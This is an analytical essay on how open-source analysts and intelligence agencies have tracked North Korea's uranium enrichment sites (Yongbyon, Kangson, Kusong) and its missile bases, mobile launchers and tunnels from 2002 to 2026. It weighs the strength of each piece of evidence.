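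Lewis found from satellite images that the timing of Hagap's construction was consistent with the big purchases of 2001 and 2002. He declined to conclude that centrifuges were inside, and he was right to be cautious, because North Korea digs so constantly that some tunnel will match almost any purchase date.

Lewis also raised the possibility that North Korea had intended Kumchang-ri for centrifuges. A press account described 17 parallel chambers there, each about 12 metres wide, and the American inspectors had said they could not rule out "other nuclear-related uses". He was not persuaded by this theory either.

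### High confidence, then "mid-confidence"

Within two years of the CIA's estimate, an American intelligence official told USA Today that the agency was "not certain there even is" an enrichment plant. The CIA's reports to Congress became vaguer. Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007) records that one report described the plant only as a "goal" and the next did not mention it.

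A former State Department official told Arms Control Today that North Korea had probably imported components for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges, and perhaps for 6,000 to 7,000. It might still have lacked essential items. Officials disagreed about whether the North could make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges need to enrich uranium.

In November 2006 a State Department official said that North Korea had largely stopped buying parts. The official acknowledged that it might have given up or learned to make them itself. Procurement tracking becomes less informative as a programme matures, because purchases can stop whether the programme has succeeded or been abandoned.

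The change became public on 27 February 2007, two weeks after a new nuclear agreement with North Korea. Joseph DeTrani, who managed North Korea work for the Director of National Intelligence, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Jack Reed asked him how good the original evidence had been that the North had "a program rather than aspirations". According to NPR's *U.S. Hedges Intel Estimate on N. Korean Uranium*, DeTrani said the agencies had had high confidence that North Korea was "making acquisitions" for a production-scale programme. He added that they still had confidence that the programme existed, "at the mid-confidence level".

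Many people took this as a retreat. A newspaper report, *U.S. admits doubts on Korea arms*, explained that the agencies defined this level as meaning that analysts had alternative views of the information, or that it was not fully corroborated. Reed told the paper that the administration's decision had done great harm. He wanted to know whether officials had mixed up "North Korea's ambitions with their accomplishments".

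AFP's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program* (2007) reports that DeTrani responded on 4 March with a written statement complaining of "considerable misinterpretation". He said the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had pursued enrichment, and that all of them had at least moderate confidence that the effort was continuing. A senior intelligence official also told NPR that moderate confidence applied only to whether the work was "ongoing and continuing today".

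The clarification was coherent, but it did not answer Reed. In 2002 the CIA had reported that the North was building a plant, and had given a capacity and a possible completion date. DeTrani defended the judgment about purchases but did not vouch for the plant. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, said more directly that the North had bought a number of parts, but that Washington did not know how far it had got.

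Politics could have distorted the judgment in both years. In 2002, the claim that North Korea had a large enrichment plant helped officials who disliked the Agreed Framework to argue against it. By 2007, doubt about the claim was useful to officials who wanted a new deal. We can't infer from these motives what was actually in North Korea.

Albright had made the fullest case against the plant four days before the hearing. He wrote that a large plant "likely does not exist; perhaps it never did", and compared the estimate to the CIA's mistaken claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges. He conceded the important difference that North Korea's tubes fit a known centrifuge part, the outer casing of a P-2. But he argued that the North might have stockpiled tubes for a plant it could not build, bought them for someone else, or prepared to scale up and never done so.

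That was a fair account of what tubes can show. His forecast was less accurate, as was that of a European intelligence official he quoted, who had seen little chance that a large centrifuge programme would surprise anyone.

New physical evidence appeared soon afterwards. North Korea said it had imported 140 tons of aluminium tubes from Russia for purposes unrelated to enrichment, according to a South Korean newspaper quoted in One Free Korea's *U-Tubed! (Part. 3)* (2008). It gave the Americans samples, on which American scientists found traces of enriched uranium. Albright suggested that the traces could have come from Pakistan if the tubes had. Second-hand equipment can carry contamination, and even North Korean uranium on a tube would not have shown how many centrifuges were running or where.

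### What Hecker saw on 12 November 2010

After expelling the inspectors in April 2009, North Korea announced that it would make fuel for a reactor of its own design. That September it told the UN Security Council that its experimental enrichment had succeeded. Few outsiders thought the program was far advanced. In October 2010 Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan published a study of the procurement record, concluding that the North could build at least a pilot plant. UPI (2010) reported that they had found no evidence that it had bought the materials for a 3,000-centrifuge plant. According to Kearney (2010), Albright thought the country might have 500 to 1,000 centrifuges. Hecker expected only a research facility with a few small cascades.

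A month later, Hecker's hosts showed him and two Stanford colleagues 2,000 centrifuges in the fuel fabrication plant at Yongbyon. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes long halls of centrifuges in closely spaced rows, which the visitors saw through the windows of a second-floor observation area. The chief process engineer said there were six cascades with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (a measure of isotope separation) a year. That would supply low-enriched fuel for the small reactor under construction nearby. Hecker calculated that the cascades, if rearranged, could instead produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

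Much of this depended on what the engineer said. The hosts hurried the visitors through, and Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running, although what he saw was consistent with their running. He estimated the size of the centrifuges by eye. He concluded that the centrifuges were most likely P-2s, based on the claimed capacity and the engineer's remark that the rotors contained iron.

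North Korea had gutted Building 4, where it used to make metal fuel rods, and installed the centrifuges there. Hecker had been inside the building in February 2008 to check that the equipment was disabled. Satellites could see its new blue roof, about 120 metres long, but not what was underneath. On the trip when he saw the centrifuges, Hecker also saw the pit for the new reactor, which analysts had already identified from overhead images. Outsiders learned of the centrifuges because North Korea chose to show them, even though this was the most closely watched nuclear complex in the country.

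The hosts said that construction had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit. But Hecker concluded that North Korea had most likely built and run the equipment elsewhere, then moved it to Yongbyon or copied it there, because it would have needed years to obtain the special materials, make the centrifuges and get cascades working smoothly. Iran had taken about twenty years to reach a comparable size.

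The argument is strongest for a workshop, because nobody makes 2,000 working centrifuges in nineteen months without earlier manufacturing and testing, and Building 4 had not been available for either. The argument for an earlier plant with full cascades is a little weaker, because Hecker could not verify that the Yongbyon cascades worked. If they did not yet work, North Korea could have been learning to run them there.

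Hecker went further and thought it highly likely that another covert plant could make weapons-grade uranium. He inferred this from motives, reasoning that a government would be unlikely to show visitors the plant it relied on for bombs. The following month, Lewis complained in Arms Control Wonk's *How Many NORK Enrichment Sites?* (2010) that a newspaper story about additional sites rested on little more than two officials' public remarks. Later reporting supported Hecker's view. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* described a plant at Kangson that had operated for more than a decade by 2018.

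### How long was it undetected?

The enrichment hall in Building 4 was at most nineteen months old when Hecker saw it, so it had not gone undetected for long. Outsiders had suspected the wider programme for years. Froscher cites reports of enrichment-related purchases from as early as the mid-1980s, and the United States had openly accused North Korea of enrichment since 2002.

Outsiders did not know the scale or location of the enrichment program. Before the visit, serious estimates ran from a few dozen working centrifuges to parts for 7,000, a range too wide to be of much use to a planner. A Western intelligence official told Albright in 2010 that there were "thousands of sites" in North Korea and "it could have been any of them".

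Governments may have known more than they published. Kelly's remark about a thousand centrifuges in 1998 suggests that they had some information the public did not, and according to The Diplomat, American intelligence used its own name for the Kangson site. The public record does not make clear when the agencies identified that site. An outsider in 2010 therefore could not tell whether Washington was keeping a location secret or had not found one.

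In its 2002 estimate, the CIA was right that North Korea was buying for production, and sceptics who expected to find only a laboratory were wrong. But the plant the CIA believed was under construction that year cannot be the one Hecker saw in 2010, because North Korea began to refit that building only in 2009. The CIA's claim about construction is therefore correct only if another plant existed by 2002.

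Procurement records offer a rough check on whether a list of sites is complete. Heinonen, using Albright's data, reports that purchases from around 2002 and 2003 could have been enough for as many as 8,000 to 12,000 P-2 centrifuges, while the hall at Yongbyon held 2,000. The difference need not mean there were other sites, since North Korea may have wasted some of the material, stored some or never obtained the other parts it needed. Heinonen knows of no evidence that it bought maraging steel, the alloy for P-2 rotors, but Hecker, citing Albright and Brannan, lists that steel among the goods North Korea's network procured.

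Even so, at the lower figure, the material for 6,000 machines was unaccounted for. An attacker who destroyed Building 4 in late 2010 would have hit every centrifuge whose location was public, but would not have known whether those were most of North Korea's centrifuges or a quarter of them.

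## Satellite images and state photographs of enrichment sites, 2010 to 2026

If North Korea built the thousands of centrifuges that its purchases of 2002 and 2003 could have supplied, it needed a place to house them. After 2010, analysts searched for a second enrichment plant mainly in satellite images. From September 2024, they could also compare those images with state photographs of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges. Much of the debate concerned a large building at Kangson, on the outskirts of Pyongyang. Researchers identified it as a suspected enrichment plant in 2018, while others gave detailed reasons for thinking it was a workshop. North Korea's photographs later made it much more likely that the building was an enrichment plant than a workshop.

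### How analysts located Kangson

Albright (2018) writes in *Revisiting Kangsong* that a defector who had worked near a supposed enrichment plant, but not in it, told the South Korean government where it was. By about 2016 South Korea had passed the claim to allied governments without judging whether it was true. Albright heard of it from officials and published the name, Kangsong, in May 2018, but did not know the exact location.

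Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the Middlebury Institute in California then searched for the site. Kangsong is a common place name in North Korea, and none of the places on the team's map fitted, according to Gudbergsdottir, who wrote the institute's account of the search. On 30 June the Washington Post printed the name without its final "g". Albright considers this one of several errors in the story, but Kangson was the Japanese colonial-era name for the right place, Chollima, a steel town near the capital. The team reviewed footage of North Korea's leaders touring factories in the area and found only one large plant that state media had never shown them visiting.

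The journalist Ankit Panda reported the find in The Diplomat that July. An American official confirmed to him that this was the site the intelligence agencies called Kangson, and Panda wrote that they had monitored it for more than a decade. One intelligence source said the agencies had noticed construction there in 2007 but had not suspected a nuclear role until 2010. Satellite images show that the site, about a kilometre from a major expressway, was farmland in May 2001 and that the main building's exterior was finished by January 2003. If the source was right, the building had stood for about four years before the agencies noticed the site and about seven before they suspected a nuclear role.

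In November 2002, the CIA claimed that North Korea was building an enrichment plant. It may have been right, since the main building at Kangson was going up that year. But the CIA cannot have based its claim on watching that building if the agencies did not notice the site until 2007. Panda thinks the claim was probably based on purchases.

### What the building looked like from above

The main building measures about 110 by 50 metres. A kilometre-long wall surrounds it and its support buildings. Apartment blocks of up to seven storeys inside the wall stand out from the simple houses nearby and could accommodate scientists and engineers. The compound also has a mural and probably an obelisk, of the kind North Korea often puts up to commemorate a leader's visit. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, the main building's roof was bare while snow covered the roofs around it, so something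 inside was giving off heat.

Most of these features would suit any valuable factory. A heated workshop would also melt the snow on its roof, for example. Only two clues were closely tied to centrifuges. Construction began shortly before the burst of purchases in 2002 and 2003, and Albright calculated that one floor of the building could hold between 5,500 and 6,300 P-2 centrifuges, close to the number unaccounted for. Lewis told Panda that his team could not say whether Kangson was an enrichment plant, but that the building was suitable and had "no obvious inconsistencies" with one.

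The Diplomat nonetheless called it an enrichment site, relying on the American official. The official's confirmation was good evidence that Lewis had found the building the agencies had in mind, but no evidence that they were right about it. Albright complained that the article left out uncertainties that governments were debating in private. He also considered the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose estimates the article repeated, one of the most "forward-leaning" agencies on North Korea. In August 2018 the IAEA reported only that the building's size and infrastructure were "not inconsistent" with enrichment, which Albright read as a weak endorsement.

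### The case against enrichment at Kangson

The first detailed rebuttal was 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson*, which Michael Madden wrote three weeks after Panda's article. 38 North is a research project on North Korea at the Stimson Center. Madden argued mainly from security and location:

- The road from the highway had no barrier or inspection post, and the main gate was of a type found at many ordinary factories. A missile factory two miles to the west had outer checkpoints and a reinforced gate.
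- North Korea puts most of its weapons plants in remote areas with natural defences. Kangson is in busy, open country through which foreigners travel.
- In a war, tank divisions would deploy along the highway to protect Pyongyang, so military planners would not want a target for air strikes beside it.
- The army brigades that build nuclear facilities are based around Yongbyon. Their move to Kangson would have shown up in satellite images or in defectors' accounts.

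Madden thought the building was probably an extension of the missile factory.

Madden argued from how North Korea usually behaves, but a government that wants to hide a plant has a reason to do something unusual, and rings of checkpoints would have drawn attention to it. He also inferred that there were no centrifuges from the apparent absence of the brigades that built Yongbyon. That inference should have been given little weight after Kumchang-ri, where analysts suspected a reactor partly because the same builders were at work, and were probably wrong.

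Albright described features of the Kangson building that seemed inconsistent with a centrifuge plant. Some American analysts believed that it held up to 12,000 centrifuges, which would require two floors of them. The windows indicated at least two storeys, but Pakistani-type plants have one, and specialists told him that two floors of centrifuges would be very difficult for a country building its first plant. He could not find cooling units on the building, although P-2 centrifuges need a constant temperature of around 20 degrees, even in hot summers. From 2009 to 2017 there were more trucks around the building than a working plant should need. One government had concluded that the building was not consistent with a centrifuge plant. Albright thought that each anomaly could be explained and that Kangson remained a reasonable candidate, but that it was too early to treat it as a definite centrifuge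 plant.

Heinonen argued against enrichment at Kangson in *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (38 North, December 2020). The upper storey probably had a concrete floor, which would suit heavy workshops. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms, which Heinonen considered too heavy for an upper floor, and placing the machines below an upper floor would be risky in an earthquake. The central hall looked higher than the six metres that P-2 centrifuges require and had windows in its roof, like the machining halls of other North Korean factories.

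Like Albright, Heinonen noted the lack of air conditioning. He also found no workshops for assembling and repairing centrifuges, and nowhere to treat new machines with uranium gas or decontaminate broken ones. A plant of this size would need 40 to 60 transfers of large uranium hexafluoride cylinders each year, yet governments watching the site had told a UN panel they had not seen any. He concluded that Kangson was probably a machine shop that made and tested centrifuge parts.

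The failure to see something at a site is weak evidence that it was absent if observers were unlikely to see it anyway. Heinonen's strongest point was the lack of visible cylinders, because governments have better satellites than private researchers and presumably watched more often. But a truck can carry a cylinder under a cover, and Panda had described an opening in the west side of the hall large enough for trucks to enter. The missing workshops could have been inside one of the other buildings.

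At the end of 2020, a strike planner would have had three serious explanations for the building: it was an enrichment plant, a parts workshop or part of the missile factory. Bombing either of the first two would have damaged the nuclear programme, but only bombing an enrichment plant would have stopped the production of weapons material. If the building was part of the missile factory, the planner would have bombed a suburb of the capital, with apartment blocks beside the target, and left the centrifuges running somewhere else.

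### The photographs of September 2024

On 13 September 2024 North Korean state media published five photographs of Kim visiting a centrifuge plant. They were the first public pictures of the country's centrifuges; Hecker's hosts had not let his group take any in 2010. One showed a large hall full of machines, and another showed a smaller, modern-looking room where some centrifuges were not yet connected. The accompanying report did not name the place.

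Experts disagreed at first about which site Kim had visited. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) suggested that the large hall might be at Yongbyon and the smaller room in an annex there or at an undisclosed site. Hecker and Robert Carlin, a former State Department intelligence official, wrote in 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea's Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) that the plant was almost certainly outside Yongbyon but that they did not know where. Lewis's team identified it as Kangson.

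The team's best evidence was a new annex along Kangson's main building, which satellite images had shown under construction in February 2024 and covered with a blue roof by April. Sam Lair, a team member, said the outline of the walls in the photograph of the smaller room lined up well with the new construction, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). In The Star's *Kim's secret nuclear factory* (2024), Lewis called the annex's odd shape and unusual columns and beams a "strong match". He also compared the photographs with a satellite image from 2002, when Kangson's main building had no roof. According to the state's report, Kim had inspected a construction site for expanding capacity, which fits a room in an annex only a few months old.

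Two months later, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the pictures were consistent with the main building at Kangson and its new annex. He referred to an "undeclared enrichment facility at Kangson". By the following July, 38 North was also describing the main building as an assessed enrichment plant.

Heinonen was not convinced, and said in Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024) that the annex had partitions better suited to offices and storage, and that Kim had probably visited a third, unknown plant. His separate reason for believing in another site was that North Korea must have installed its first Pakistani centrifuges in the late 1990s, when inspectors were living at Yongbyon and Kangson did not exist. That is a good argument for an early laboratory, but it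 doesn't show that the laboratory grew into a plant or is still in use.

Some of the earlier objections have weakened. The machines in the 2024 photographs have many small pipes, which Hecker and Carlin, like Heinonen himself, took to be cooling coils. Albright had noted that some centrifuge designs are water-cooled, though the P-2 is not, so a newer design might explain why analysts found no large air-conditioning units. In March 2026 the IAEA also cited Kangson's "power supply and cooling capacity" as features it could compare with another building. Photographs from June 2026 show that North Korea was willing to put centrifuges on an upper floor, at least in a newly designed building.

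The pictures show centrifuges in 2024 but are poor evidence of what was in the hall before. Panda wrote that by 2018 North Korea might have been enriching uranium there for as long as fifteen years. But it could have used the hall as a workshop first and brought in the cascades later, as it had when it turned a fuel workshop at Yongbyon into a centrifuge hall. Albright had already suggested that Kangson might have been converted. Heinonen's 2020 conclusion could therefore have been correct when he wrote it, even if the building is an enrichment plant now. If the plant ran for an extra decade, North Korea would have a much larger stock of weapons material, which it could have moved anywhere.

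### Matching a photographed room to a building

To locate a room shown in an indoor photograph, analysts need details visible both inside the room and from above. A finished roof hides most of them, so analysts use satellite images from the construction period, when footings, columns and inner walls are exposed. They estimate the size of the room by counting repeated objects, such as centrifuges in a row, and compare its plan with that of the building. Then they check that the dates fit, since a room that looks newly fitted out should belong to a building with a recently finished exterior.

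Unusual details, such as an oddly shaped wall or a doubled beam, are better evidence of which hall a photograph shows than matching dimensions, because they are much less likely to recur by chance. Lewis and Lair (2025) report that the main hall at Kangson, the first two halls at Yongbyon and the original halls at Kahuta, Khan's plant in Pakistan, are all 93 metres long inside. A hall's length may show that it follows the Pakistani pattern, but not which hall it is. In its first analysis of the 2024 photographs, 38 North mentioned Yongbyon's 93 metres of open floor when it suggested that the large hall in them might be at Yongbyon.

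Even a careful match can be wrong, because analysts can compare a photograph only with buildings they have already found. If Kim had visited an unknown plant built to the same plan as Kangson, Kangson might still have looked like the best match. This is unlikely for 2024, because the unknown plant would also have needed a new annex of the same odd shape as Kangson's, under construction at the same time.

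### The second plant at Yongbyon

Analysts were much better placed to study the next building because they watched it almost from the first day of construction. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) dates the first sign to an image of 9 December 2024, which showed a grid of holes at a small compound near Yongbyon's plutonium-separation plant. Builders typically dig such holes for the concrete footings of a large building. By April 2025 a steel-framed building was up, and Lewis and Lair measured its central hall at about 95 by 24 metres. The exterior looked complete by 26 May.

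On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency was monitoring a new building at Yongbyon with "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant". He did not publish an image or coordinates, but three groups of analysts soon identified what was probably the building. 38 North's *North Korea Continues to Improve Nuclear Posture* (2025) reports that all three agreed it resembled Kangson and had a layout suitable for centrifuges.

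The new building at Yongbyon closely resembled the one at Kangson. *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from Beyond Parallel, a CSIS project on Korea, gives its outside dimensions as about 120 by 48 metres, against 115 by 52 at Kangson. But analysts were inferring the new building's purpose from that of the older one, which no inspector had entered. If Heinonen was right that Kangson was a workshop, the new building might have been one too.

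In March 2026 Grossi said that the new building's power supply and cooling also resembled Kangson's and that workers were probably fitting out the interior. An image from 2 April showed a probable standby generator. That month the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that North Korea was building a "probable" enrichment facility at Yongbyon, according to KEYT. Beyond Parallel was still cautious, citing the inspection of Kumchang-ri as a reason not to call any North Korean facility nuclear without a visit. It also asked why the building was beside the plutonium plant when the existing centrifuge halls were almost two kilometres to the south.

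Kim visited a newly opened centrifuge plant on 3 June 2026, and state media again published photographs without giving a location. At first, reporters could not tell whether he had been in the new building or a previously unknown plant. Five days later, according to the Arms Control Association, Grossi said that the interior in the photographs was consistent with what the IAEA had observed of the new building from outside.

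In a report dated 28 August, the IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment facility. The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026) summarises the findings. The photographs indicated cascades on both the upper and lower floors, and the building had room for up to 28 cascades like those pictured. The agency also saw indications that the Kangson annex had begun operating in January, about 21 months after builders finished its exterior.

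Independent analysts agreed on 28 cascades but disagreed by a factor of two on the number of centrifuges. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites an expert's estimate of about 4,600. VERTIC, a London group that works on treaty verification, estimated about 9,184, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. The lower estimate implies about 164 centrifuges per cascade and the higher one about 328.

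Floor space provides a rough check on the two counts. If both storeys of the central hall are 95 by 24 metres, 4,600 centrifuges would have about one square metre each, while 9,184 would have about half that. In the other North Korean halls that Lewis and Lair measured, each machine has between 0.5 and 0.7 square metres, and the newer halls are generally more tightly packed. This favours VERTIC's count, unless the upper floor is smaller than the lower one or North Korea has left room to add machines later. By these analysts' figures, the plant could make about 85 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year with 4,600 centrifuges and about 160 kilograms with 9,184.

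The 2024 photographs had produced a similar spread of estimates. The first 38 North analysis counted 70 centrifuges in a visible row and estimated that the large hall could hold 1,680. Lewis and Lair, who were sure the hall was at Kangson and knew its dimensions, estimated 3,936. Neither set of pictures could show whether the machines were working.

North Korea was meanwhile enlarging its original plant. It had doubled the floor space of the 2010 centrifuge hall by 2013 and added an annex in 2021 or 2022. According to The Korea Times, Grossi told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that builders had started another extension in mid-September and finished the outside by late October. *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) reports that the news service NK Pro had already found the work in September. An extension to a working enrichment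 plant is probably for enrichment, but it may not hold more centrifuges. Jacob Bogle, a private satellite analyst, argued in 2024 that the Kangson annex was for supporting equipment. Nobody outside North Korea has seen a picture from inside the latest extension.

The speed with which analysts found these additions is a poor guide to the chances of finding a secret plant. Researchers and governments look at Yongbyon constantly, and North Korea must have known that they would see the new building within weeks. Kangson, where few were looking, was first publicly identified seventeen years after construction began.

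### The dispute over Kusong

In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told a parliamentary committee that North Korea had enrichment facilities at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. Neither Seoul nor Washington had officially described Kusong, a city about 50 kilometres northwest of Yongbyon, as an enrichment site. The United States protested, accused Chung of leaking classified information, and stopped sharing some intelligence on North Korea with the South.

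The Korea Times reviewed the dispute over Kusong and the evidence behind the claim. A South Korean security investigation reportedly found that Chung had not leaked American intelligence. His ministry said he had relied on public reports and had named Kusong at his confirmation hearing the previous July, before he took office.

The public evidence is thin. In July 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security cited a "knowledgeable" official who said that the Panghyon Aircraft Plant in Kusong might once have held up to 300 centrifuges. If they performed as well as those Hecker saw, they could have made about six kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one weapon every four years. That output is closer to a pilot plant's than a production site's, and Panghyon could be the early laboratory that Heinonen thinks must exist. In 2024 Bruce Bennett, a researcher at RAND,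 named a different site, a large underground facility in Kusong's Yongdok district, but said only that it might be used for enrichment.

The ministry also cited a CSIS report. Victor Cha, who runs Korea research there, replied that CSIS had never published a report on enrichment at Kusong and that the cited report was about triggers for high-explosive tests.

Washington's reaction is therefore the most interesting evidence. The newspaper suggested that it may mean the United States regards Kusong as a nuclear site. That is a reasonable inference, because American officials would have had less reason to be angry about a claim that was not in their own files. But they might also have wanted to punish an apparent leak or protect a source, whether or not the information was accurate. Even if they are right about Kusong, the reaction does not show how many centrifuges the site has, whether they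 are running, or whether the site is the aircraft plant, the underground facility or somewhere else, so a planner could not have used it to choose a target.

In November 2026, the AFP story in The Korea Times listed Kusong with Yongbyon and Kangson as places where North Korea "is believed" to enrich uranium, without saying who believed it. Grossi's statements in June and August referred to operating enrichment facilities only at Kangson and Yongbyon, so the list could easily mislead readers into thinking that the evidence for all three sites was similar.

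### How many plants are still unknown

Estimates of the number of enrichment sites differ partly because people count different things. In September 2025 Chung said that North Korea was operating four facilities, including Yongbyon, according to PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons*. In 2018 Panda reported that American military intelligence had detected another covert site besides Kangson, but he gave no location. In his study, Heinonen expected at least three locations: an early laboratory, Yongbyon and one more plant. He didn't think Kangson was that plant, but if it is, only the laboratory on his list has yet to be found.

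These counts leave out any sites that nobody suspects yet. Hecker and Carlin wrote in 38 North that they did not know how many centrifuge facilities North Korea had, or where they all were. For their estimates of weapons material, they explicitly assumed that North Korea had about as much enrichment capacity outside Yongbyon as inside it. Later estimates that count only the halls in photographs are based on the assumption that there are no others.

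State media published pictures of Kim at enrichment or nuclear-material plants in September 2024, January 2025 and June 2026. If the pictures have been matched to the right buildings, foreign analysts had already found every building he was shown in. This may be because they have found nearly all the plants there are, or because North Korea publishes pictures only from plants it has given up trying to hide. By 2024 it had little to lose by showing Kangson and much to gain from advertising its capacity to make bombs. The photographs fit both explanations equally well.

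## Missile bases, mobile launchers and warhead storage

Enrichment plants don't move, so analysts who find one can check it again in each new satellite image, but missiles are harder to track. North Korea carries most of its ballistic missiles on mobile launchers, vehicles that transport, raise and fire them, and crews can drive the launchers out of their bases before a war begins. A launcher averaging 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres two hours after a satellite photographs it. Images taken hours before an attack are therefore little help to an attacker, who has to know where each launcher is when the bombs arrive.

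### How a launcher hides, moves and fires

*Undeclared North Korea*, a November 2018 report from CSIS's Beyond Parallel project, describes how the launcher crews would probably operate. It is based on decades of interviews with defectors and officials, and it calls this picture preliminary. In peacetime the launchers stay in tunnels at missile operating bases, which also contain the unit's headquarters, barracks and stores. If North Korea saw a war coming, crews would drive to a shelter on the base to arm, fuel and check their missiles. They would then disperse to other tunnels or to launch points surveyed in advance, "often no more than a wide spot in a road".

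After firing, a crew would quickly drive somewhere else to meet a support unit carrying new missiles, warheads, fuel and a crane. The crew would rarely return to its base, because North Korea expects an enemy to bomb its bases repeatedly. If an attack came without warning, crews could also fire from inside the base.

A crew with a liquid-fuelled missile needs about 30 minutes from reaching the launch point to driving away. In that time an attacker has to spot the launcher, make sure it is not a decoy and get a weapon to it, which American aircrews found very hard against Iraqi launchers in 1991. Solid fuel shortens the time in view because the missile leaves the factory with its propellant already inside, so the crew does not have to fuel it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *North Korea Military Power* confirms that solid-fuelled missiles can be ready sooner, but does not estimate how much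 sooner. North Korea first flew a solid-fuelled intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the Hwasong-18, in April 2023. By September 2025 it was producing another new ICBM, the Hwasong-20, and had tested a solid-fuel motor probably meant for it, according to the Arms Control Association.

The military also makes launchers harder to find between firings. The Defense Intelligence Agency describes troops working at night or under cloud, covering equipment with nets, and using decoys and transmitters that send false signals.

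The support units may be better targets than the launchers. Beyond Parallel's researchers judged that a missile unit could carry on after losing one launcher but would struggle to fire again without the vehicles that reload it. Destroying those vehicles would not stop the first missiles, however, and even a few nuclear missiles could do catastrophic damage.

### The undeclared bases

Press reports and defectors had named more than 65 places as ballistic missile bases. The CSIS researchers reduced these to between 15 and 20. Some of the reported bases were anti-aircraft or coastal-defence sites. Others were a single base listed under several names, because one source gave the county and another the nearest town. By November 2018 the researchers had located 13 of an estimated 20 bases. Beyond Parallel has since raised the number located to 15 and published reports on nine of them.

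Unlike other countries' missile bases, North Korea's are small and roughly built, with few paved roads or large buildings. Most are in narrow, dead-end mountain valleys, often with only a simple checkpoint at the entrance. Analysts can recognise a base by its combination of barracks and headquarters, drive-through shelters for preparing missiles, and tunnel entrances wide enough for a launcher.

The newest of these reports, Beyond Parallel's *Undeclared North Korea* (2025), covers Sinpung-dong, a base 27 kilometres from the Chinese border. North Korea started building it in about 2004 and had largely finished by 2014, but nobody had published a detailed study of it before August 2025. Trees and bushes now cover the shelters and tunnel entrances, so analysts have trouble finding them in satellite images except in winter.

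The researchers think Sinpung-dong probably houses a brigade with six to nine ICBM launchers. They inferred this from the buildings, interviews and how North Korean missile units are usually organised, but acknowledge that there is "no reliable information" on the unit's size.

The estimate of 15 to 20 bases has stayed the same since 2018 while its definition has changed, so locating 15 of 20 does not show that analysts have found three quarters of the bases. In 2018 the estimate covered missile operating bases. Beyond Parallel's *Undeclared North Korea* (2024), on the base at Yongnim, applied it to bases that were "operational or abandoned", and the Sinpung-dong report included maintenance sites and stores for missiles and warheads. If the total includes all of these, there must be fewer than 15 to 20 active bases; otherwise, there are more sites to find than the estimate implies.

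Analysts who search for familiar features are also more likely to find bases that resemble the ones they know. In March 2025, The Korea Daily's *North Korea constructs missile base disguised as golf course near Pyongyang* reported that analysts at the James Martin Center had identified a long-range missile base under construction beside the grounds of a former palace residence just south of the capital. If they are right, North Korea is building at least one base outside the remote mountain valleys where its bases are usually found.

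The new sites reported in 2026 are of different kinds. In July, experts told Radio Free Asia that buildings near the South Korean border were most likely for rocket or missile systems (*North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say*, 2026). Joseph Bermudez of CSIS saw "no reason for civilian activity" on that scale, but nobody had seen any weapons there. In October, Zwirko's *North Korea upgraded coastal missile site ahead of recent test launches* (2026) identified new launch facilities on an east-coast beach at Sangum-ri, where Kim Jong Un had just watched missile tests. State media publicise such tests, so a test site is relatively easy to find, but it reveals little about where launchers would go in a war.

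### What "undeclared" meant

The 2018 report caused a political row because the New York Times presented the bases as evidence of "a great deception", five months after Kim's summit with President Trump in Singapore. Leon Sigal, a former member of the newspaper's editorial board, pointed out in 38 North's *The New York Times' Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018) that North Korea had not agreed to limit its missile deployments and that American intelligence had long observed the bases. CSIS had seen only minor changes since 2011 at Sakkanmol, the base it described in most detail.

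Others confirmed that the bases were already known. The Hill's *Trump* quotes the president's tweet that "We fully know about the sites being discussed". The Nation's *How 'The New York Times' Deceived the Public on North Korea* notes that the press had reported an underground Scud base around Sakkanmol after a missile launch in March 2016.

South Korea's presidential spokesman, Kim Eui-kyeom, also said that the report contained nothing new and that the North had never promised to close the bases. Kim and Smith (2018), in *Hidden North Korean missile sites are 'nothing new,' South Korea says*, understood his further remarks to mean that the CSIS research was more detailed than the information Seoul and Washington had. The Korea Times (2018) quoted him as saying the reverse, that intelligence agencies had watched the bases "in a much more detailed way using military satellites". The direct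 quotation is better evidence, and it makes more sense as a defence of his government.

Beyond Parallel later replied that ten UN Security Council resolutions ban North Korea from developing and testing ballistic missiles. The missile programme did violate those resolutions, but North Korea had not broken any promise to Trump by failing to list its bases.

If governments had been watching these bases for years, the number that private researchers have found is a poor guide to how many are on a military's target list for a strike.

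### How many tunnels?

The estimate of up to 14,000 underground facilities is one of several:

- In 2003 Bermudez put the total at 11,000 to 14,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Thousands of North Korean tunnels hide arms secrets* (2003). A South Korean intelligence source gave the paper a similar figure, several hundred large factories and more than 10,000 smaller sites.
- South Korea's intelligence service gave a figure of 8,200, including 180 munitions factories, as Arms Control Wonk (2005) reported.
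- A South Korean army major, Park Sung-man, wrote in 2015 that the United States believed there were 6,000 to 8,000, according to Stars and Stripes (2015). This included shelters under empty buildings.
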